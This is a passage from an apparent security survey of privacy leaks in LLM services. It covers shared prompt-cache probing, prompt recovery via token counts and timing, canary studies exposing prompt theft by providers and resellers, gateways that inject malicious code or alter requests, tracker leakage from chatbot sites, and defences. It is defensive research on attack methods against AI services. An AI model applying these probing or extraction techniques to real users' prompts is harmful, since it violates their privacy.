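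Other gateways have the same problem as OpenRouter. Sun and colleagues set up five open-source gateway programs, and none gave each customer a separate provider account by default. When two customers shared an account, all five programs let one detect the other's cached prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A large gateway would also struggle to get enough separate accounts. Anthropic separates caches by workspace and allows an organisation 100 workspaces, while OpenAI creates an extra organisation only on request.

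OpenAI now warns about "cache-hit probing across users". It suggests that a company with many customers put a different key in each customer's requests to help keep their cache use separate. That company has to do this itself, and its customers may be unable to check that it has.

Most of the evidence about gateways comes from counts of cached tokens. Sun and colleagues also analysed 380 response times, but a classifier that used them to tell cache hits from misses was right only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They had not designed the measurements as a proper test of timing, and they timed whole replies instead of the wait for the first token, so a better test might be more accurate. Still, someone who saw only delays would have missed much of the sharing these audits found.

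### From detecting a prompt to reading one

In all of these audits, the researchers also controlled the victim account, which sent random letters or other text made up for the test. The audits show that one customer could detect another's prompt on certain services at certain times, but not that anyone has recovered, or tried to recover, a stranger's private prompt.

Detecting a real prompt would be harder than the audits suggest. In half of the measurements in Gu and colleagues' test, the victim had already sent the prompt, whereas most of a real attacker's guesses would be wrong, so false alarms could easily outnumber genuine hits. The attacker couldn't simply repeat the test to find out which hits were genuine.

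Gu and colleagues also tried to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time, but could not make it work in practice. Each step has many possible tokens, and one wrong token makes all later guesses fail because the cache requires an exact match. In early experiments, they could not reliably detect one extra matching token. They did not rule out better attacks, and thought recovery might be easier when the prompt was a known template with gaps for personal details.

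Sun and colleagues got further by using token counts instead of times. On one commercial gateway, they recovered a sequence of eight words that they had planted from a second account. The recovery program was not given the sequence, but it was given the four words that could appear in each position, which left 4⁸ = 65,536 possibilities. The experiment took 258 requests, about half of them to check that the signal came from the planted text.

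Two attempts with eight possible words at each position ended early because one reply in each did not show the expected match. Sun and colleagues estimate that recovering eight words from a dictionary of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests with the same checks, though an attacker who accepted more mistakes could send fewer. The method also needs counts that are exact to a single token. Of 11 Grok versions that Sun and colleagues examined on one gateway, only one consistently gave such counts, and two gave counts only in blocks of 128 tokens. They found no commercial service on which they could reliably recover arbitrary text.

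## What is documented about intermediary services in use

In the cache audits, researchers sent made-up prompts to see what one customer could learn about another. In 2026, other groups studied what happens to prompts after they reach the companies that handle them. They found attackers stealing prompts from model providers, gateways using secrets from their customers' requests, and chatbot sites sending conversations to advertising companies. None of these parties needed a timing attack, because they had the text or a summary of it.

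### Two million prompts with planted secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the largest study, in which the security company Dragos put fake secrets in two million prompts. It reports that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and privacy settings had been ignored. HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer.

According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, a news report on the study, Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The planted secrets included unique web links and working keys to Amazon cloud accounts, which were empty and logged all activity. Security researchers call such bait a canary. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so any attempt meant that someone had read the prompt. Dragos could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model, gateway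 and privacy setting.

Dragos also tried to find out which companies' systems a prompt passed through on its way to a model. It traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

The earliest theft dates from mid-July. The largest involved a couple of hundred keys that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Each key was in a single request, and the attackers stole every request from those periods. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, though nobody has confirmed this.

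In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention setting, which means the provider should not routinely store the prompt or reply. This setting can't protect a prompt from an attacker who copies it on arrival. None of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them.

In some cases the attackers tried a key within hours. They then searched the Amazon account for files and passwords, and tried to switch on AI models there. Secrets from two of the providers were used together on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both. A canary detects only the use of a planted link or key, so it is unknown what the attackers did with the rest of the stolen text.

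Timing can't explain the largest theft. Carlini and Nasr's attack on unknown text works only if the victim sends the same message many times, but each stolen key was in only one request. An Amazon secret key is also a random string of 40 characters, far more than the delays in one reply could plausibly reveal. Where the provider had rejected the request, there was no model reply to time.

### Resellers and ignored privacy settings

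Some of the people Dragos caught collected prompts without breaking into anything. They sold access to AI models on an open marketplace at the lowest prices and logged their customers' requests. Several seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on a server. Dragos also found a gateway that was forwarding some of its customers' requests to this marketplace without telling the customers. The gateway's operator told Dragos that this had stopped.

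These sellers resemble the intermediary service in Carlini and Nasr's scenario more than the breached providers do, but unlike that service, the sellers could read every request in full.

Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The lab opened the links from about two-thirds of the requests that carried a no-data-collection or Zero Data Retention setting.

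An opened link is weaker evidence of misuse than an attempt to use a stolen key, because a program may open a link only to check it for malware. But 24 days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy, even if they were investigating Dragos's complaint.

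MiniMax, another company that runs its own models in China, has offered an explanation for similar behaviour. Dragos has not said whether MiniMax is the lab it caught. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, covers MiniMax's statement of November 24. MiniMax said its security software had collected links from some of the requests that other companies forwarded to it, including requests with a Zero Data Retention setting, and had automatically opened some of those links. It said it had stopped the software from doing this on the affected routes and deleted the links. It found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or replies had reached outsiders, apart from the visits to the links. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and advised users of three of them to treat any secrets they had sent as leaked.

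OpenRouter, a gateway, said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model), some only as a precaution. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter had not named the three providers by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos hasn't named the three it found either, and they may not be the same three. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* that one provider, Together, has disclosed a leak of prompts in June and July 2026.

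Dragos probably missed some misuse, because the canaries would not detect a company that stored every prompt it received but never opened a link or tried a key.

### Gateways that change requests or use what is in them

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes running gateways inside sealed hardware, points out that a gateway's customer can't tell whether an answer is exactly what the provider sent. An ordinary gateway can also read and change the request before passing it to the provider.

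In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid gateways bought on Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine gateways (one paid and eight free) inserted malicious code. Seventeen, about 4 percent of the sample, touched Amazon keys the researchers had planted. One stole cryptocurrency using a private key that belonged to the researchers. Two used triggers designed to make their attacks harder to detect, so the test may have missed attacks by other gateways.

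Even an honest gateway can expose its customers if it buys access from someone dishonest or uses a leaked key. To study this, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key, which other people used to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. They also set up poorly secured decoys, which attracted two billion tokens of traffic. This traffic contained 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running in a mode where it acts without asking for approval, so a malicious reply could have made it run a command on the user's computer. Because the researchers operated the decoys, they received the credentials directly and did not have to infer them.

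These figures come from a market of cheap and free access, so they are weak evidence about large commercial gateways. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 somewhat more conventional gateways, which had English-language websites, public prices and ordinary payment methods, and offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the model's developer, and the other ten charged the same or more. The researchers sent the same requests to the gateways and to the developers, and repeated most of the tests 11 to 18 days later.

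| What Wu and colleagues checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers to factual and reasoning questions, first round | 7 of 10 cheap gateways and 2 of 10 others differed from the developer's own service |
| Malicious additions to code and set-up instructions | None confirmed in 3,332 replies |
| Obedience to a ban on using tools | 4 gateways returned tool calls anyway in the first round, and none did in the second |
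| Number of input tokens reported | 5 gateways reported about 4,200 to 60,000 more than the developer did |

The difference between cheap and expensive gateways could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A difference in the answers also doesn't prove that a gateway substituted a cheaper model, because extra instructions or different settings can change answers.

The lack of malicious code is consistent with Liu and colleagues' results. If nine in 428 gateways inserted malicious code, a random sample of 20 would include no such gateway about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent only harmless, separate requests containing no secrets, which might not have triggered an attack. They warn against combining their rates with those from other studies.

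The token counts are the most relevant to Carlini and Nasr's scenario. For one question, OpenAI's own service reported 36 input tokens, while two gateways reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. All three gateways reported that 4,224 of these tokens came from a cache. A fixed, cached surplus of this size could mean that the gateway was adding a hidden template of about 3,000 words to every request, or that it was miscounting, perhaps to charge more. Wu and colleagues could compare a surplus this large with the account balance at only one service, and there the customer paid for the extra tokens.

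If the templates exist, these gateways add text around users' messages without telling them. Wu and colleagues couldn't see what the text contained. One gateway reported a surplus of about 59,500 tokens and seemed to be wrapping requests in instructions for a coding assistant, which plausibly has an innocent purpose. Nothing in the results suggests that any gateway added text to affect response times.

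Wu and colleagues did not test whether gateways keep customers' conversations. They note that a gateway can store everything and still return correct answers, so a customer who sees only the replies cannot tell whether it does.

### Chatbot sites that send conversations to trackers

Many websites load trackers, which are scripts from other companies that measure visits or help target advertising. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined what trackers received from 42 chatbot sites in May 2026. Some of the sites, such as ChatGPT, belong to the company that runs the model, while others, such as Poe, give access to other companies' models.

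| Type of site | Sites tested | Sent conversation titles | Sent exact prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Health, legal or education | 17 | 8 | 5 |

All nine sites that sent exact prompts also sent titles. The researchers signed up, asked two questions in separate conversations, switched between the conversations, and recorded everything the browser sent. They then repeated parts of this test in a modified browser that logged which script had read which part of the page.

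Much of the leakage seems to be accidental. Trackers routinely collect the title of the page a visitor is on. On a news site the title is a headline, but many chatbot sites give each conversation its own page, with an automatically written title that summarises what the user asked.

The exact prompts included messages the researchers had invented, one on a health site about feeling anxious and sleeping badly and others on legal sites about the user's immigration status. Each time the user submitted a prompt, You.com sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it.

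Of the 21 sites that sent titles, 19 also sent trackers the user's email address, sometimes in scrambled form. On 15 of them, a single company received both the email address and the title or prompt, so it could link the conversation to a named person. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent both in the same request to Meta and ByteDance. Bekos and colleagues recorded what the companies received, but not whether anyone there read or used it.

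The researchers accepted every cookie request and did not change the privacy settings, so a more careful user might have leaked less. They did not test mobile apps. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers in question before the second part of the study.

*Tracking Conversations* (2026), an earlier study of 20 chatbots, found that three leaked conversations more directly, by sending their text to Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that records what visitors see and do on a page. Fifteen of the 20 sent the conversation's web address to at least one outside company. The address doesn't contain the text, but the company could use it to read the conversation if it is open to anyone with the link.

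Even a title gives a tracker more than most timing attacks could, because it often states the topic outright.

### Whether anyone has used timing on real users

None of the misuse described here involved response times, and the researchers who demonstrated timing attacks used prompts they had written or chosen themselves.

The field studies would probably have missed a timing attack because they looked for other things. Dragos could detect only people who used a planted secret, such as a key or a link, and someone who learned from delays that a message was about medicine would have neither. Wu and colleagues looked for changes in replies and bills, and Bekos and colleagues looked for the text of conversations in outgoing traffic. A list of response times would not have stood out in either study.

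The model provider is better placed to notice an attack, since it receives the crafted queries. But many ordinary services ask a model to sort users' messages by topic before answering them, and a crafted query asking whether a message concerns medicine would look much the same. Services also resend messages for ordinary reasons, such as a failed connection or a request for another version of the answer. Tests of a shared prompt cache are no easier to recognise, because they use requests that begin with the same text, as normal use of a cache does. A provider might become suspicious if it saw the same private message 100 times, each time with a different odd question, but only if it were looking for this.

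Providers have missed much more obvious attacks. Thieves took complete prompts from the three providers that Dragos found, in at least one case months before the study ended, and used stolen keys to make tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems. The providers learned of the thefts only when someone else told them.

A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that timing attacks don't happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a timing attack on real users has taken place, and a 5 percent chance that such an attack would become public. Hearing of no cases should lower the 20 percent only to about 19 percent.

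A better reason to think that intermediary services rarely use timing attacks is that the dishonest sellers and gateways in these studies could simply read their users' messages. Outsiders, such as an internet company or another customer of the same provider, can't read the messages, so a timing attack might be worth the effort for them. An internet company that only recorded encrypted traffic would also send nothing to the provider, so the provider would have no unusual requests to notice.

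## How much a response time can reveal

Even when a timing attack works, the attacker learns only a limited amount from each reply. Information theory can be used to calculate this limit. It measures the uncertainty about a hidden value, called its entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a value that is equally likely to be any of N possibilities has an entropy of log₂ N bits. Rounded up, this is also the number of reliable yes-or-no answers an attacker needs to find the value by repeatedly halving the possibilities. If some possibilities are likelier than others, the entropy is lower because the value is easier to guess.

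For a statement that is true with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is one bit when p is 50 percent and zero when the answer is certain.

### Bits per answer

An attacker who infers a yes-or-no answer from a delay will sometimes get it wrong. If the attacker is right with probability p whichever answer is true, one reply can carry at most

1 − H(p) bits.

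In Carlini and Nasr's experiment with a hidden number, the timing matched the answer 97.2 percent of the time for the best wording of the question and 56.2 percent for a plain wording. H(0.972) is about 0.18, so the response time reveals at most about 0.82 bits per reply with the best wording, compared with at most about 0.01 bits with the plain wording. The best wording can therefore reveal more than 70 times as much, even though its accuracy is less than twice as high.

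The same kind of calculation puts some of the passive tests on a common scale. The figures below assume that all the messages are equally likely and that wrong guesses are spread evenly across the other messages.

| Test | Evidence | Accuracy | Bits per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages, GPT-3.5 | Times | 94.7% | 0.70 |
| Two messages, Claude 3 Opus | Times | 60% | 0.03 |
| 50 medical questions, quiet server | Times | 14.4% | 0.24 |
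| 50 medical questions, simulated busy server | Times | 6.4% | 0.05 |
| 50 medical questions, either server | Packet sizes | 77.6% | 3.6 |

The last three rows are Wei and colleagues' results at their lowest temperature setting. A choice among 50 questions has an entropy of 5.6 bits. On the quiet server, guesses from timing revealed about 4 percent of that, compared with 64 percent for guesses from packet sizes.

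A series of arrival times can carry more than one bit, unlike a yes-or-no answer. Ignoring network delays, Carlini and Nasr needed only 20 replies to pick out one question from 1,000. The choice had an entropy of about 10 bits, so each reply must have supplied at least half a bit on average.

The question about the first digit yields less than 0.82 bits in practice. An answer can carry a full bit only if "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and only about one number in nine from 1 to 1,000 begins with any given digit. The entropy of the answer is therefore H(1/9), or about 0.50 bits, which is the most even a perfectly accurate reply can reveal. If the reply is right 97.2 percent of the time, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", it reveals about 0.38 bits. A fast reply then means "no" with near certainty, but a slow one means "yes" only about 81 percent of the time, because the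 true answer is "no" for most numbers and a few of those produce a slow reply by mistake.

Later questions about the same digit reveal more, because each "no" leaves fewer possibilities. Eight digits remain after the first "no" and seven after the second, so "yes" becomes more likely each time. With perfect replies, finding the first digit this way takes 4.9 questions on average and reveals 3.2 bits, or 0.65 bits per question.

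### Short numbers, long numbers and ordinary text

A whole number from 1 to 1,000 has about 10 bits of entropy if every value is equally likely. A sixteen-digit number has up to about 53 bits, though a real card number has fewer because its opening digits identify the issuer and its last digit is a check calculated from the others. The simplest limit on any attack, given in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), is that the number of queries must be at least the secret's entropy divided by the bits each query leaks.

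| Accuracy of each answer | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers, number up to 1,000 | Fewest answers, sixteen digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 54 |
| 99.3% | 0.94 | 11 | 57 |
| 97.2% | 0.82 | 13 | 66 |
| 56.2% | 0.01 | about 900 | about 4,800 |

These are minimums for a perfectly efficient attacker. Asking about one digit at a time can take up to 26 and 143 answers respectively.

An attacker who can tolerate some failures needs fewer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a version of the limit that allows for this. If the secret has K equally likely values, each query leaks I bits, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of failing, then

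number of queries ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) ÷ I.

At 0.82 bits per answer, an attacker needs at least 66 answers to recover a sixteen-digit number, or 58 if one failure in ten is acceptable. Tolerating errors helps a little, but the number of bits leaked per answer matters far more.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven models, using attacks such as extracting a developer's hidden instructions. When the attack adapted to earlier replies, doubling the leak roughly halved the number of queries. Attackers needed about a thousand queries if they saw only the answer, about a hundred if they also saw the model's probabilities, and a few dozen if they saw its full reasoning. These attackers could all read what the model wrote, so the counts don't apply to timing attacks, although the formula does.

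The information in ordinary text is harder to quantify, because nobody can list everything a person might type. Eight words picked at random from a list of 2,048 have an entropy of 88 bits. Real sentences have less entropy per word, since each word makes some others more likely, but messages are usually much longer than eight words. A timing attack that yields a fraction of a bit per reply is therefore a poor way to read a message, and is better suited to answering a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it concerns medicine.

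Entropy measures how hard a secret is to guess, not how much harm disclosing it would do. Whether a person has a particular disease is at most one bit, so a limit of 0.82 bits per answer does very little to protect that fact, even though it gives a card number considerable protection.

### When repetition helps

Repeating a measurement helps when the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one reply doesn't make an error in the next more likely. In that case, if each answer is right 97.2 percent of the time, the majority of three answers is right 99.8 percent of the time. If each answer is right 56.2 percent of the time, an attacker would need about 235 repeats for the majority answer to reach 97.2 percent.

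Delays on a network come fairly close to this ideal. Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, in *Timeless Timing Attacks*, note that the number of measurements an attacker needs depends largely on jitter, the random variation in delays, and that much of it comes from the network path. Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, measured how far repetition can reduce it. They had a server wait for a known time before replying and recorded tens of millions of response times, over a local network and across the internet. Their model of a response is roughly

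response time = processing time + travel time + jitter,

where processing time is always the same for the same task, travel time is constant, and the jitter in each measurement is independent of the rest.

With 500 measurements, the best-placed computer in one internet test could detect a difference of 50 microseconds, with false alarms and misses both below 5 percent. With 10,000 measurements, 31 computers could detect differences smaller than 35 microseconds. Location also mattered. The best quarter of the computers could detect differences a third the size of those the worst quarter could detect, although greater distance from the server didn't noticeably increase the jitter.

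Crosby and colleagues also found that the average combines measurements poorly. Most replies arrive close together, but a few arrive very late and distort the average. Times near the fast end of the range, such as the time that only 1 percent of replies beat, were much more reliable, although the single fastest time was not.

A rejected draft in speculative decoding can delay the next token by tens of milliseconds, about a thousand times the differences that Crosby and colleagues could detect. Network jitter is therefore probably not the main obstacle to a timing attack on a language model if the attacker can repeat the request. Variation in processing time is a bigger obstacle. Crosby and colleagues found that heavy load on a web server added only about a microsecond of jitter after 1,000 measurements, but Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie found that the time per token on OpenAI's servers could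 more than double between measurements.

Repeating the question doesn't help when the model misreads it the same way each time. Carlini and Nasr's best question failed on about 28 of every 1,000 numbers, because the large model answered wrongly or agreed with the small one when it shouldn't have. If the system always chooses the most probable token, it will normally make the same mistake on the same number every time, so accuracy stays at 97.2 percent even after 100 replies. If the system chooses tokens partly at random, repetition may help on some numbers, but on a number that the model usually gets wrong, it only makes the attacker surer of the wrong answer.

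The same problem is worse for the plain question. Both models usually gave the same answer to it, so there was no timing difference for repetition to reveal. The figures of 235 repeats and 900 answers assume random errors, but most of the errors here were not random, so even unlimited repeats might not be enough for this question.

Real servers are not perfectly consistent either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, sent the same 500 requests to an open model that always chose the most probable token, and changed only the batch size, the number of requests the server handles at once. Without speculative decoding, the average reply was 737 tokens long at a batch size of 1 and 674 at a batch size of 32. Tiny rounding differences can change which word the model chooses, and that changes the rest of the reply. Other customers' traffic can therefore affect what the model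 writes as well as how fast it writes. This might occasionally correct a misreading, but it also adds noise unrelated to the private input.

### Measuring the system in advance

An attacker can't interpret a delay without first knowing which response times are fast and which are slow. For each OpenAI model, Carlini and Nasr recorded 500 replies to learn how to tell just two messages apart. For the experiment with 1,000 questions, they needed at least 100,000 replies, which would take about 28 hours at one request a second.

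This preparation can go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on four commercial models on one day, then repeated it over the following month without retraining:

- On Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, the success rate stayed high throughout.
- On GPT-4 Turbo, it declined slowly.
- On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it stayed high for about a month and then suddenly fell to the level of random guessing.

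Carlini and Nasr think OpenAI changed the way it ran GPT-3.5. They are less sure about GPT-4, where OpenAI may have been adjusting its servers continually, or the load may have changed because customers were using the model differently. The attack on Claude 3 Opus worked well only after Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes to correct the timings, so that result is less useful to an intermediary service than it looks.

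Random guessing yields zero bits, but an attacker who can't read the replies gets no warning when response times stop revealing anything, because its classifier keeps producing answers that look the same as before. The attacker can check the classifier by sending messages it already knows, but this takes more requests, and it may have to start again each time the timings change. The only published comparison of this kind seems to cover one month in 2024, so it is unclear how long a signature would last on a current service.

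### Server load and grouped tokens

Most of the timing differences in Carlini and Nasr's active experiments come from speculative decoding, which works best on a server with few requests. Checking drafted tokens takes extra computation. A server with few requests has computing power to spare for this, but on a busy one, rejected drafts use time that could have gone to other customers' requests.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on a widely used open-source server. With an 8-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems, speculative decoding made the system 1.73 times as fast at a batch size of 1 but only 1.21 times as fast at 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a steeper fall for coding agents, from a speedup of more than 2.5 times at a batch size of 1 to a slowdown above 32. According to *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026), the benefit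 generally shrinks as load rises, except when the target model accepts an unusually large share of the drafts.

A smaller average gain doesn't necessarily mean a smaller leak. A rejected draft still forces the target model to do another run, and each run takes longer in a large batch, so the extra delay could even grow. But the noise would probably grow too, and the speed measurements don't show which effect is stronger. Wei and colleagues' test suggests that load reduces the leak, since the attacker's guesses yielded 0.05 bits under load instead of 0.24, but they simulated the load by adding random delays instead of running a busy server. If the provider turned speculative decoding off at busy times, this leak would stop during those times.

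Grouping tokens had a larger effect in the published tests. On Claude 3 Opus, an attacker who used only the times learned 0.03 bits per reply, compared with one bit when the attacker also used packet sizes to correct for the grouping.

Timing can also miss something that another signal shows clearly. Fahey found cache sharing at Groq from token counts, but not from response times. Fahey did not control for server load or time of day, and names both as possible influences on how caches behave.

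### Request limits, cost and visibility

An attacker who needs many replies may run into the provider's limits on how fast a customer can send requests. Fahey paused for half a second between requests, partly to stay within those limits. Over about 9,000 requests, the pauses alone add up to 75 minutes. That delay is only a nuisance for a researcher, but an intermediary service has to collect its replies while the user's device still has the message and will still send it.

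Getting the 66 answers in the table above would require sending the same private message 66 times. If the whole prompt were 928 tokens long, the median for conversations in Microsoft's 2024 records, somebody would have to pay for about 61,000 input tokens for one card number.

Sun and colleagues, who studied shared prompt caches, warn against treating request limits and cost as security. Both affect whether an attack is practical, but a provider usually sets its limits and prices for other reasons, and can raise the limits or cut the prices at any time. The researchers needed about 16 requests per bit to recover eight planted words, even though they used exact token counts instead of timing.

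Needing many requests also makes an attack easier to detect. Yan and Zhang argue that a single test of a prompt cache reveals at most a few bits, so anyone trying to recover a long secret must try many different continuations of the same text. Ordinary users of that text don't do this, and the provider can recognise the pattern without knowing which part is secret. Their argument is about caches, but similar arithmetic applies to crafted queries aimed at a long number. A service that wanted to know only whether each user's message was about medicine could ask once per user, which would leave no such pattern but would give many wrong answers.

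### Faster and newer systems

Carlini and Nasr's attack succeeded more often on the larger models within a family, and more often on each later release of GPT-4 they tested. They linked the increase across releases to OpenAI's growing use of methods that save time on easy text. If that increase had continued, models in 2026 would leak more than those of 2024 did.

Drafting methods have become faster. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes one that makes a model almost five times as fast as it is without drafting, and about 30 percent faster than the best earlier methods do. This could make timing attacks easier or harder. A method that speeds up predictable text the most increases the relative difference in time between easy and hard passages. But if every step takes a fifth of the time, a delay of 75 milliseconds shrinks to 15. That is still long compared with the differences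 Crosby and colleagues measured, though a busy server would hide it more easily.

Better drafting may also make the speed more even. Liu and colleagues found that methods with a trained drafting component, such as EAGLE, had a high and stable acceptance rate on many kinds of text. A simpler method that copies phrases from earlier in the conversation varied much more, and did especially well when editing code. An even rate gives an attacker less to measure, but Wei and colleagues still got 0.24 bits from timing on a server running EAGLE.

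Models that reason before they answer are harder still to assess. In the first-digit experiment, the answer came at the start of the reply, so the attacker knew where to look for the delay. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering. Liu and colleagues found that speculative decoding speeds up this reasoning about as much as it speeds up ordinary text, so the content could still affect the total time. But long reasoning also leaves more room for unrelated variation.

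Nobody appears to have measured how many bits a crafted query can extract through timing from a commercial model in use today. McDonald and Bar Or's 2025 tests covered newer models but did not use crafted queries. When Jones and colleagues described leaks from speculative decoding in October 2026, they cited two studies first published in 2024, one by Carlini and Nasr and the other by Wei and colleagues. The 0.82-bit figure comes from comparing two open models' answers, with no network and no other customers.

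## Defences and what they cost

Most published defences are designed against other attackers, such as an internet company that watches encrypted traffic or a stranger who shares a prompt cache. An intermediary service, by contrast, writes the template and sees only how long each reply takes. To stop it, a defence must keep the private input from affecting the response time or limit how much the service can ask about that input.

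| Defence | What it hides or limits | Effect on a service that sees only delays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate output | Gaps between tokens | Partial, because the end of the reply still shows | Costs estimated, no attack tested against it |
| Random padding | Packet sizes | None | Tested on a live service |
| Grouping tokens | Some of the gaps | Partial | Simulated, and in use at some providers |
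| Extra packets | Sizes and some of the gaps | Small | Simulated |
| Separate prompt caches | Other customers' prompts | None on crafted queries | In wide use |
| Sealed gateway | The text, from the gateway's operator | Stops changes to the request but leaves the delays | Tested prototype |
| Fixed, reviewed templates | The questions a service can ask | Partial | Proposal only |
| Limits on repeated requests | The number of questions | Partial | Proposal only, though a relative exists for caches |

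### Sending the reply at a constant rate

Carlini and Nasr suggest that the server send one message at fixed intervals. If the model has no new token ready, the server sends an empty message. If several tokens are ready, it sends one and keeps the rest for later messages. Once encrypted, an empty message looks like any other, provided they are the same size.

A faster clock reduces delay but uses more bandwidth. With a tick every 10 milliseconds, Carlini and Nasr found almost no added delay but 50 to 300 percent more traffic. With a tick every 80 milliseconds, at least 90 percent of messages carried real text, so traffic grew by less than 10 percent, and each token arrived 4 to 13 milliseconds later. They considered this acceptable because very long gaps were rare in GPT-4o's replies.

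These figures are not quite consistent. If all messages are the same size, 50 to 300 percent more traffic at a 10-millisecond interval means the model generated a token every 15 to 40 milliseconds. A server that sent only one token every 80 milliseconds would then fall another 40 to 65 milliseconds behind with each token. Carlini and Nasr may have measured traffic or delay in some other way.

The best clock interval also depends on the speed of the model. At the 88 tokens a second that ComputeSDK measured for Anthropic's service, a 10-millisecond clock would send only about 14 percent more messages, while an 80-millisecond clock would make a 200-token reply take 16 seconds instead of about 2.3. The provider can't adjust the clock for each request, because a clock that ran faster on easy text would bring the leak back.

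Carlini and Nasr say that sending tokens at a constant rate would stop their attacks completely, but they don't report testing the attacks on a server that does this. A constant rate hides the gaps between tokens, which most of their attacks relied on, but it doesn't hide when the reply ends unless the server disguises that too.

Sending tokens on a slow clock may even make the length of the reply easier to measure. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie inferred how a model had classified a text from the length of its reply, and their main difficulty on GPT-4o was that response time predicted length poorly. If the server sends exactly one token per tick, the number of ticks equals the reply's length in tokens.

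With a fast clock, the messages stop when the model finishes, so a slow reply still ends late. An attacker could exploit this with crafted queries that ask for a "yes" or "no". In the first-digit experiment, a rejected draft delayed the second token. In a reply of only a word or two, the same delay could make the messages end later.

To hide the length, the server would have to keep sending empty messages until every reply reached a standard size. The median reply in Microsoft's 2024 conversation records was 41 tokens. If the standard size were 500 tokens, a typical reply would need about 12 times as many messages, and longer replies would still be distinguishable.

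Empty messages also work only against someone who can't decrypt them. In Carlini and Nasr's scenario, software on the user's device decrypts the reply. If the company wrote that software, the software could ignore the empty messages and record when the real ones arrived. The part of the device that hides the text from the company would therefore also have to remove the empty messages, without revealing when it did so.

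A provider could instead turn off speculative decoding, which would remove this cause of the delays. On the school mathematics problems that Jones and colleagues tested, replies would then take about 1.5 to 3.4 times as long. The total time would still depend on the length of the reply.

### Padding, grouping and extra packets

Providers have mostly hidden packet sizes instead. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began adding random padding to its AI products' replies in 2024, after Weiss and colleagues showed that packet sizes reveal token lengths. In June 2025, McDonald and Bar Or told 28 providers about their attack, Whisper Leak, which detects conversations about a chosen topic. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to change anything, and several never replied.

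According to Microsoft, OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" to each piece of a streamed reply and filled it with random text of varying length. Microsoft later did the same, and Mistral added a field called "p" with a similar effect. The user's software can ignore the extra text, but someone watching the encrypted traffic can no longer work out a token's length from the size of its packet.

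McDonald and Bar Or tested this on GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft, by collecting traffic with and without the padding. Their classifier's average precision fell from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, where guessing would score about 50. They still thought the attack was probably no longer practical, and Microsoft agrees. A drop this small can matter because false alarms easily outnumber correct detections when the topic is rare. In their earlier projections, a classifier set to catch one target conversation in ten produced mostly false alarms on every model with a score below 94 percent.

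Padding does not protect against an attacker who sees only delays, because it changes the size of packets but not when they arrive. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that timing partly explains the precision that remained after padding.

Sending several tokens together removes some of the timing information, because an observer sees one arrival time instead of several. McDonald and Bar Or simulated this by merging packets in recorded traffic. Groups of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, but the attack's score on GPT-4o mini, running on OpenAI's servers, fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 percent. Providers that already grouped tokens, probably for other reasons, were still vulnerable, as the timing-only results for Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown.

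Grouping also can't remove a delay that happens before a group is complete. If a rejected draft delays a token by 75 milliseconds, the group containing that token may arrive 75 milliseconds late.

McDonald and Bar Or's own preference was to add fake packets at random moments. Unlike a constant rate, this never holds back a real token, but it doubles or triples the traffic. They simulated it as well, and reported times and sizes separately:

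| Model and provider | Times alone, before | Times alone, after | Sizes alone, before | Sizes alone, after |
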